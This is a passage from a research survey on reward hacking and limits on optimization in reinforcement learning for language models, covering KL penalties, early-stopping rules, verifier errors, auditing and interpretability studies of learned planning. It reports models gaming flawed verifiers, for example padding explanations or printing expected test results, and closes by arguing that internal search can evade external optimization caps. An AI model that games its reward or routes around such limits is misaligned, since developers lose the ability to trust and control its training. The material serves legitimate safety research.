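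In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) in every run. After one pass through the data, true reward was 0.19 with ordinary training and 0.39 with gradient regularization. After two passes it was zero in both cases, so gradient regularization had only delayed the hacking.

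The paper's alternative first trains the model briefly on clean data, with no loophole, and records the main directions in which the weights move. Reinforcement learning may then change the weights only along those directions. True reward stayed above 0.5 after two passes. The study is preliminary, covering one model and one type of loophole, and the method needs clean examples of the task. Still, the result suggests that the direction in which the weights move can matter more than how sharply the reward changes.

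Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, in which training periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. Resets improved the results for three of the four models trained to summarize posts, even though they seem to defeat the purpose of a KL penalty. The changes compound, as with repeated rounds of best-of-n, and in theory k rounds lead to the same ideal policy as a single round with the penalty divided by k.

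| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The figures are win rates against reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model. For Pythia 1B, no value of β did as well as resets, though a smaller one should have if resets worked only by weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the resets' advantage to the later part of each round. Once the reward had stopped rising, the gradient shrank and the proxy became more accurate on the model's current responses, which gave the next round a better starting point. This required continuing each round long after the reward levelled off.

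On AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest model and worse for the other two. Resets may be a good way to get more out of a flawed reward model, but they remove any fixed limit on the total distance from the original model, so they don't keep an agent close to a policy that people trust.

### When prompts share the same weights

The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty treats each prompt separately. With a pass-or-fail verifier, it implies that hacks make up the same share of passing answers after training as before. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this prediction in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a network small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly.

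The network had about 100,000 parameters and learned the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. It could answer with any two-digit string. For each product, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many products shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the total number of verifier errors fixed. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, and the formula predicts that this share stays the same for any β.

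Over ten runs per setting, that share fell to an average of 2.5% when each product had its own wrong answer, and the network got 97.4% of products right. When all 64 products had the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. Individual runs in this second setting ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was slightly below the starting level. But with a learning rate three times as high, wrong answers increased in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. GRPO with groups of eight gave a similar increase.

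Shared weights explain the difference. Suppose that the verifier accepts a fraction V of the network's answers. A wrong answer that passes then has an advantage of 1 − V, and the same answer has an advantage of −V on a product where it fails. If a fraction u of the products accept it, and the network gives it equally often on all of them, the average push is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

Every product uses the same weights, so these pushes partly carry over from one product to another. A wrong answer that passes for 75% of products becomes more likely when the network passes half the time, and less likely once it passes more than 75% of the time. If a wrong answer passes for only one product, training on nearly all the others pushes it down. This is a simplification, because the network gives some wrong answers mostly for products where they pass, and products don't all affect each other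 equally.

To check this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each product its own copy of the network, so that training on one could not affect another. In the shared network, each doubling of the number of products with the same wrong answer had raised the share of wrong answers by 2.1 percentage points. With separate copies, the increase was 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When all 64 products accepted the same wrong answer, the separate copies still reached 95.9% accuracy.

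A KL penalty moved the shared network back towards the formula's prediction, but this was not always an improvement. When each product had its own wrong answer and β was raised to 0.3, training no longer reduced wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty kept the network to its original mixture of right and wrong answers, when training without it would have reached a better one. Such a penalty helps only when the original mixture is better than the one training would reach.

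The effect also changes which verifier errors are worth fixing. Li and colleagues started from a network with a wrong answer that every product accepted and a separate wrong answer for each product, then removed one kind or the other. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, so a developer who only counted errors would have rated them equal. But removing the shared wrong answer led to 98.7% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for removing the separate ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

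Nobody has yet measured this effect in a language model, where outputs that share a mistake would usually contain the same kind of error in different text. Li and colleagues also taught their network the wrong answers beforehand, so it didn't have to discover them. If the account does apply to language models, the UK AISI runs were close to the worst case, because the same few flaws worked on every problem and the models seldom passed the tests without exploiting one.

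## Can training be stopped before the proxy goes wrong?

Unlike a KL penalty, early stopping leaves the training objective unchanged and only limits how long training runs. If each update moves the weights by at most a small distance s, then T updates move them by at most T × s, so a network that stops early stays fairly close to its starting weights. Its behaviour may still have changed a lot, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on some outputs. Stopping also preserves whatever the network has learned so far, including any planning. The case for stopping early is that true reward often rises before it falls, but the proxy keeps rising throughout, which makes the right stopping point hard to identify.

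### Why true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall with geometry. If an agent has a finite number of states and actions, its policy can be represented as a point with one coordinate for each pair of state and action. Each coordinate measures how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps given less weight. The policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so every reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction.

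The points for all policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. It has faces because no count can fall below zero, so a policy reaches a face when it stops taking some action altogether. The corners are policies that never randomize.

The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree, once we ignore any part of a reward that is the same for every policy. At 0° they rank all policies identically. At any angle below 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises true reward. But training eventually reaches a face and has to slide along it, and the new direction may lower true reward.

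In a two-dimensional example, a walker in a field earns proxy reward for every kilometre travelled north, but the designers want the walker to get as far as possible in a direction 40° east of north. After 1 km the walker reaches a straight fence, and the only way to get further north is to follow it for 2 km in a direction 60° west of north.

| Stretch | Proxy gain | True gain if the true direction is 40° east of north | True gain if it is 40° west of north |
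|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km north | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 km along the fence | 1.00 | −0.35 | 1.88 |

The proxy keeps rising along the fence while the true reward falls. If the true direction were 40° west of north instead, following the fence would be best. Someone who knows only that the angle is at most 40° can't tell which case they are in.

### A rule for when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop before the first step for which

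proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction.

In the field, the length is 1 and sin 40° is about 0.64, so the threshold is about 0.64 per kilometre. Walking north gains 1 per kilometre, so the walker continues. Following the fence gains only 0.5, so the walker stops there. If the fence ran 30° west of north, following it would gain 0.87, and the rule would allow it.

To see why the rule works, suppose a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, so it gains cos φ per unit of distance. The least favourable true reward lies θ away on the other side of the proxy, which puts it at φ + θ from the step. That reward falls if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. On the path that raises the proxy fastest, each new face can only lower the rate of gain, so the danger never goes away once it has appeared. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the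 rule then picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. (Their printed pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.)

They tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, using the strength of a regularizer as a stand-in for training time. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, random reward. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it also gave up true reward, with average losses ranging from 10% in randomly generated environments to 44% in a grid with a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, while a quarter of the cliff runs lost more than 71%. The rule gives up this reward because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle, even though true reward would not have fallen in most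 runs without it.

The rule also needs a reliable upper bound θ on the angle. If the real angle is larger, the result can be as bad as without stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by measuring true reward on some examples, where that is possible. They also suggest collecting more feedback at the stopping point, improving the proxy and then continuing training. They prove that this eventually reaches the best policy if the feedback becomes as accurate as necessary.

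A small angle can be much harder to get than a high correlation. In the language model with three possible answers, the proxy's correlation with true reward is 0.88 on ordinary output, but the angle between them is exactly 90°. The angle weights all three answers equally, while the correlation gives little weight to the odd answer because the model produces it only 2% of the time. Following the proxy's direction leaves true reward at 0.74 until the mediocre answer disappears, and then true reward falls to 0.40. A KL penalty accounts for the odd answer's rarity, which is how it reached 0.86.

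### Sudden changes in larger models

Smaller models may not show a developer when to stop training a larger one. In an early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained networks of very different sizes on four simulated tasks: traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They saw reward hacking with five of nine hand-built proxies. With those five, larger networks earned less true reward, and with four of them the drop was sudden.

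In one traffic task, the network controlled a car joining a highway. The true reward was for short commutes, and the proxy was for high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size left it stopped on the ramp, which raised the average speed but made the average commute longer. The unrestrained agent in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic test similarly blocked on-ramps.

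Tests on the smaller networks would have given no sign of this, so Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. The sudden changes they found appeared as network size increased, not during a single training run. The results therefore show that a safe stopping point for one model may be unsafe for a larger one, but not that a run will go wrong without warning.

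The geometry suggests one possible cause. The best policy for a reward is usually a corner of the polytope. As a proxy gradually changes, the same corner stays best until another overtakes it, and the best policy then jumps to the new corner. In Karwowski and colleagues' smallest example, which had two states and two actions, true reward began to decline at such a jump. A similar jump might happen when a network becomes large enough to represent a corner that smaller networks could not.

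Pan and colleagues also tested whether distance from a trusted policy could reveal the bad policies. Their detectors compared each network's action probabilities with those of a small network known to behave acceptably. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one (guessing would achieve 50%). Each of the three reported detectors did well on some of the five tasks, with rates of up to 89%, but fell below 60% on at least one. A stopping rule that relied only on distance from a trusted policy would probably be just as uneven.

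### What a flawed verifier cannot reveal

The signal developers watch most closely is the share of answers that pass the verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how misleading this share can be in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The paper assumes an unchanging verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 70% to 90% while q rises from 30% to 60%, the share of correct answers falls from 49% to 36%, even though the pass rate looks excellent. In general, correctness falls whenever

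p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

Training can raise q even though the verifier rewards correct answers and accepted errors equally. Suppose that a prompt has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, and that each has its own adjustable score. Plain gradient training then changes the logarithm of the ratio of the error's probability to the correct answer's at the rate

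(1 − p) × (probability of the error − probability of the correct answer).

So whichever accepted answer starts out more common pulls further ahead. The ideal policy under a KL penalty would keep their ratio fixed.

Moya and colleagues ran small simulations in which the verifier accepted two thirds of answers at the start. They varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and the pass rate rose in all three cases. When 10% were wrong, correctness kept rising. At 30%, it rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell from the start, so it was best not to train at all.

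Monitoring the same data more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Moya and colleagues prove this by relabelling the accepted answers. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B and rejects C.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's result | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| First possibility | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Second possibility | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

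If one training run took place under each possibility, with the same starting weights and random choices, the model would see the same prompt and write the same answer in both runs. The verifier would give the same reward, so the weights would change in the same way, and every later step would match too. The two runs would therefore have identical records of every prompt, answer, reward, weight and gradient.

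A monitor that reads only this record must judge answer A the same way in both runs, so it is wrong in one of them. A method that uses the record to adjust training must also make the same adjustment in both runs. The adjustment should make only the wrong answer rarer, but that answer is B under the first possibility and A under the second, so no adjustment can work for both. The record would also be the same if A and B were both correct, so it can't even show that the verifier makes errors.

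The argument covers KL penalties and gradient regularization because neither depends on which accepted answers are correct. A KL penalty limits how much the probability of errors can change, but not whether it rises or falls. The argument also covers early stopping, because a rule based only on the record stops at the same step whichever accepted answers are correct, even though correctness might still be rising in one case and falling in another. The geometric rule avoids this problem only because its bound on the angle provides information about true reward.

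This result rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, and many labellings are absurd. For example, a programmer who sees that answer B just prints the expected test results can reject any labelling that calls it correct. A method can also work well on a particular task without a guarantee. Still, the proof shows that any guarantee needs some knowledge of correctness from outside the verifier.

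### Auditing some of the answers

Moya and colleagues propose getting that knowledge from audits, which check whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method estimates which change in the weights would make the audited errors more likely and pushes the weights the opposite way. This push alone could also make correct answers rarer, since they depend on the same weights, so the method removes the part of it that would slow the growth of the pass rate. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so a push that lowers the share of errors without affecting the pass rate must raise the share of correct answers by the same amount.

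Moya and colleagues tested it on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint in which the last pair was right and the rest was wrong, so a copied hint passed the verifier's check. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran reinforcement learning for 20 rounds with no KL penalty.

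| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Audits of every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The last row is the most informative. A developer who could audit every accepted answer could simply reward the correct ones. Auditing a quarter of them worked almost as well and took about 72 labels per run instead of 293. The simpler push, with nothing removed, was slower but ended with slightly more correct answers (98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter), so the information from the audits seems to matter more than how the method uses it.

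This was an easy case for auditing because there was only one kind of error, it was common from the start, and the audits were always right. Random audits would rarely catch an error that appears once in 10,000 answers, and they can't correct an error that the auditor doesn't recognize.

### Signals that developers could use

Several recent proposals rely on a warning sign that developers can measure during training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to compress each response into a small set of features, keeping only what helps to predict people's preferences. They then use these features to measure how far each new response lies from those the language model gave before reinforcement learning, allowing for how much the earlier responses vary. A response counts as an outlier if a distance that large would occur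 by chance less than 1% of the time. A rising share of outliers is a sign of reward hacking.

In real training runs across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers. Miao and colleagues propose using the share of outliers to decide when to stop training. This signal needs no new labels during training, but without them it can't distinguish an unusually good response from a hack. It would also miss a hack that resembles ordinary responses.

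Another approach is to examine the verifier before training starts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features of a request determine the decision. They therefore knew the true reward for every explanation, which is rare in experiments with real language models.

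They first wrote test explanations of known quality and measured how often each flawed verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. A verifier that checked only the final decision did this 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. Another checked whether the features in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. It ranked the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time, and it was optimistic, meaning it tended to score explanations above their true reward.

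They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier. With the optimistic verifier, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871. With the verifier that checked only the decision, almost every answer soon passed, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps and the true reward hardly changed.

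The test before training, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure would occur. The optimistic verifier did some harm in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the harm was clearly larger than chance would explain, but the amount varied too much to predict. Within the first third of training, the number of cited features rose above its normal range, while the length of the explanations stayed unremarkable. Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted this sign, and it may be the most useful finding for deciding when to stop. A developer who knows a verifier's blind spot can watch for the behaviour it fails to penalize, but this won't help with undiscovered blind spots.

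The simplest proposal is to score the model regularly on a separate evaluation and stop training when the score falls. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run after two drops in a row and keeps the best saved version. It was tested only on simulated training curves. In 60% of the simulated runs with human-feedback training, the evaluation score peaked and then fell, and in the rest it kept improving. EvalStop caught 99% of the runs that went wrong and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% and stopped 25% of the healthy runs, because the loss levels off in both kinds of run.

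Noisy evaluations weaken the method. When the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 0.12, EvalStop caught 70% of the bad runs and stopped 14% of the healthy ones. The simulated scores fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after their peak, so errors of that size could easily hide a real decline. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing step is testing the method on real training records.

The evaluation is also a proxy. Moskovitz and colleagues needed a measure of true reward to set their thresholds on proxy reward, and EvalStop likewise works only if the evaluation score falls when true reward does. Choosing among the six or so versions saved during a run puts little optimization pressure on the evaluation, but the pressure grows if developers use the same evaluation to choose among hundreds of runs.

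## Do trained networks search internally?

A network could satisfy any of the limits described so far and still compare many plans before it acts. Researchers have started to look inside trained networks to see whether they do.

### Search, goals and rewards

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score highly on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how a system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A network could likewise do well on a task without searching, by using responses it learned in training.

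Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. The objective the network uses to score its plans may not match the training reward.

People often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a network compares plans, that it does so in pursuit of a goal, and that this goal differs from the training reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, and is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. If the agent goes to the red objects, it has learned something other than the reward, but it may be moving towards anything red without searching. If it compares several routes and takes the shortest one to a blue door, it is searching for what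 its designers rewarded.

### A Sokoban agent that forms plans

The strongest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on this game by reinforcement learning. The agent was model-free, meaning it had no built-in search procedure or explicit model of how the game works. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. After training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

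Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. To look for plans, they used probes, small classifiers trained to predict one piece of information from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, a probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. The probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square.

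The probes were scored with F1, which is 1 when a classifier catches every case and raises no false alarms. In the second layer, they scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Similar probes given the raw contents of the square scored between 0 and 0.31, and adding the eight neighbouring squares raised that only to about 0.4. So the network, not the probes, had computed where the boxes would go.

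The probes' predictions form a map of the pushes the agent intends to make. Bush and colleagues watched these maps change while the agent computed. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the way to another one. Over the next few rounds of computation, the agent switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. This suggests that the agent evaluates its plans, but the evidence comes from inspecting hand-made examples.

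A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plans to test whether the agent relied on them. They built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's internal numbers along the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

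| What the edit changed | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Bush and colleagues made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs. Still, the gap is large, and it shows that the agent acts on these plans.

The agent also solved more levels when it had extra computation before its first move. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of each level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and its plans became more accurate during the wait. In one set of 200 levels, a first push that looks promising blocks a corridor. The agent solved none of these levels when it moved immediately and the vast majority when it waited. Editing the right step into its plan also let it solve, without waiting, levels that it otherwise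 failed.

Bush and colleagues also examined a saved copy of the network from every million steps of early training. The copies whose plans the probes could decode well were also the ones that gained from waiting. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation would be weak evidence without the edits.

Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in other network designs and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. Waiting let a network with nine layers and one round per move solve an extra 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels, but a network with one layer and nine rounds solved only an extra 0.8%. The researchers leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. Their main network stores its information in a grid that matches the board, which probably makes planning easier to learn.

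### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. They identified 59 of these as path channels, which store future moves. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

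1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Small patterns of weights, called plan-extension kernels, carry each piece on to the next square. They work forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for turning corners are weaker, so paths run straight where they can.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
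4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet. On an open grid, 221 squares lie within ten steps of a box, but only 61 lie within five. Searching five steps from each end therefore covers 122 squares instead of 221 and takes half as many rounds, which helps a network with only nine layers of computation per move. The network grows many paths at once, which then compete, whereas a textbook search program examines options one at a time.

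Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the path channels had stored, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%. They also changed the numbers in the channels for box and agent movements, which redirected the agent's next move 88% of the time. When they removed the connections between a "down" channel and a "right" channel, two equally good routes both stayed active, as the account predicts.

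They also strengthened the network's plan-extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, which let it solve a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Memorized responses would be unlikely to work on a board that much larger. Four other networks trained separately had the same main components.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that combines a network with a hand-written tree search. The network also plays well without the search, when it processes the board once and gives each legal move a probability. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network considers later moves even in this single pass. On difficult puzzles that the network solved, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

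To test whether the network used information about a later move, the researchers ran it on a slightly altered board and copied its internal numbers for one square into a run on the original board. The network's choice of first move changed unusually strongly when they did this for the square where the later move would land. They also found a component that passes information from the later move back to the first one.

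Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for later moves in the same network and found traces of the seventh move in a sequence, counting both players' moves. The probe's accuracy for that move was low, though still better than for a random network. In 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it compares lines instead of anticipating only one. But the results depended heavily on the type of position. The copying test also showed no significant direct role for an opponent's move to a separate square, although the probes detected some information about such moves.

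A network may find a good move by looking ahead and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which one of Leela's middle layers had the correct move but the final output was a different one. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions. The network mostly replaced sacrifices and other forcing moves with quieter ones, and steering it away from safe play recovered the solution in 71.7% of the puzzles. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher for the correct move than for the one it played.

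Leela's training complicates its use as evidence that search can arise without design. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the network learns to predict how often the engine's tree search visits each move. Nobody built look-ahead into the network, but its training examples came from a program that looks ahead. The Sokoban agents had no such examples.

### Planning in language models

In studies of language models, "planning" usually means that the model selects a later word in advance and chooses the words before it to fit. This is weaker than comparing plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require evidence that an internal representation both causes the later word and shapes the text leading up to it.

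The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. The first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "a starving rabbit". Representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead, and some of the earlier words changed too. The evidence is persuasive, but *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that it covers only a few examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

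Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed each model's activations at a single point near the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, to match a different rhyme. The second line then tended to end in the new rhyme, and the words before it changed too. In another test, they removed the first line and asked each model for the last word of the second. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

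Other studies found much less planning. Hanna and Ameisen also changed the rhyme in models from the Qwen-3 family, with up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but their new lines led up to it no better than the original lines did. These models chose a rhyme ahead of time but didn't prepare for it. The evidence for planning was stronger over short distances. The largest model wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant", and suppressing its representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely.

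Part of the disagreement comes from the standard of proof, since Maar and colleagues accept a line as evidence of planning if it leads to its rhyme more often than chance. Their changes to a model's representations may also alter the rhyme without affecting a plan. If someone alters the representation of the last word in the first line, a model that improvises could look back at the altered word when it needs a rhyme.

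Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that most models rhyme by looking back at the end of the first line. In the largest models of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes. It did so up to 63% of the time, give or take about 15 points because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched. They kept using the word at the end of the first line, so they weren't using the information that the probes found at the line break as a plan.

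A model can also plan on one task and improvise on another. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the small model Gemma-2-2B the same couplet that Haiku was given. Gemma also ended its line with "habit", but its representation of that word had no effect until it wrote the word. On programming tasks, Gemma sometimes did plan. When it wrote a comma in code to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it already represented the "1" that it would need later in the line. After Nainani and colleagues suppressed that representation, Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

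All these models are weak by current standards, and there are reasons to expect stronger ones to plan more. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. They also suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning may encourage it. In ordinary language-model training, the model always continues from the correct text, even if it would have written the wrong word itself, so poor preparation does little harm. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own earlier words.

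### Search in written reasoning

Language models can also search in their written output, by trying one approach, finding a mistake and trying another. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan appears in the output and implicit when it stays in the network's internal activity. The models that learned the Countdown number puzzle by chaining attempts and checks were searching explicitly. Bush and colleagues point to similar self-correction in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

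Writing also removes a limit on how long a search can last. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it can read its earlier text and continue from there. The Sokoban agent similarly gains computation when it stands still. Taufeeque and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of network often paused before acting without being forced to, and its plans changed faster during those pauses.

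Visible reasoning is much easier to inspect than internal activity, but it may leave out the step that mattered. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. In those cases the text looks like a search, but the model had probably settled on its answer before it began to write.

### What the searches aim for

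The Sokoban results show that training can produce search that nobody designed, but they provide less evidence about goals. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers in the path channels work like a score, since targets make them positive and obstacles make them negative. They therefore call their network a mesa-optimizer, and say its internal score differs from the training reward "in benign ways". The reward penalizes every step, but the score does not depend on path length. The network favours short routes only because a short path usually connects a box to a target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

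The internal score does differ from the reward here, but this looks more like the result of an imperfect method for finding short routes than a sign of a separate goal. The agent still pushed boxes onto targets, as its designers wanted. An agent that planned competently towards something its designers never rewarded would be better evidence of a separate goal. The maze agent would be an example if it compared routes to red objects. None of the Sokoban, chess or language-model studies found such an agent. Leela's rejection of winning moves isn't evidence of a separate goal either. Sandmann and colleagues found that its training target would put almost all the weight on the correct move, so playing a different one is a failure to learn the target fully.

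None of these studies compared networks trained with and without a limit on optimization. The closest thing to one is a small term in Bush and colleagues' training that discouraged the agent from becoming too certain of its moves. It is equivalent to a KL penalty with random moves as the reference policy and a coefficient of 0.01. With five possible actions, the penalty is at most 0.01 × ln 5, or about 0.016 per step, while the reward for completing a level is 10. The agent still learned to plan, but this barely tests mild optimization, because the penalty is so weak and nobody would trust the reference policy.

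## Can internal search get around the limits?

Some trained networks compare plans before they act, even though nobody designed them to. This suggests an argument against every limit on optimization that developers apply from outside the network.

1. Each limit applies to something developers can set or measure, such as a score, the probabilities of outputs, a number of samples or the length of training.
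2. A trained network can search internally for a good plan.
3. It can do so while staying within the limit.
4. So a cap on training need not cap how hard the trained network optimizes.

The first step follows from how the limits are defined. The second has direct experimental support. When Bush and colleagues edited a Sokoban agent's plans, its moves changed to match. Researchers have also trained networks to write out a search. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes Searchformer, which learned to imitate a standard search algorithm on Sokoban and then to solve puzzles in fewer steps. The last two steps rest mostly on inference, and how well they hold depends on the limit.

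### What a KL budget allows

Suppose a network imagines m complete episodes, each drawn with the same probability as under the reference policy. It scores them internally and acts out the best one. Nobody outside sees the rejected candidates, but the network's behaviour has exactly the same probabilities as that of a program that draws m samples from the reference policy and keeps the best. KL divergence depends only on those probabilities, so both use at most the best-of-n figure,

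ln m − (m − 1)/m

nats. With a budget of 10 nats, ln m can be about 11, so the network can choose among about 60,000 candidates.

| KL budget (nats) | Candidates the network can choose among |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 400 |
| 10 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion |

Training can also produce the best-of-n policy. *BOND* shows that this policy is optimal under a KL penalty with β = 1/(n − 1) if the reward is essentially the logarithm of the share of reference outputs that score no higher than the given output. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is the same whether a program, a network or the training procedure does the selecting.

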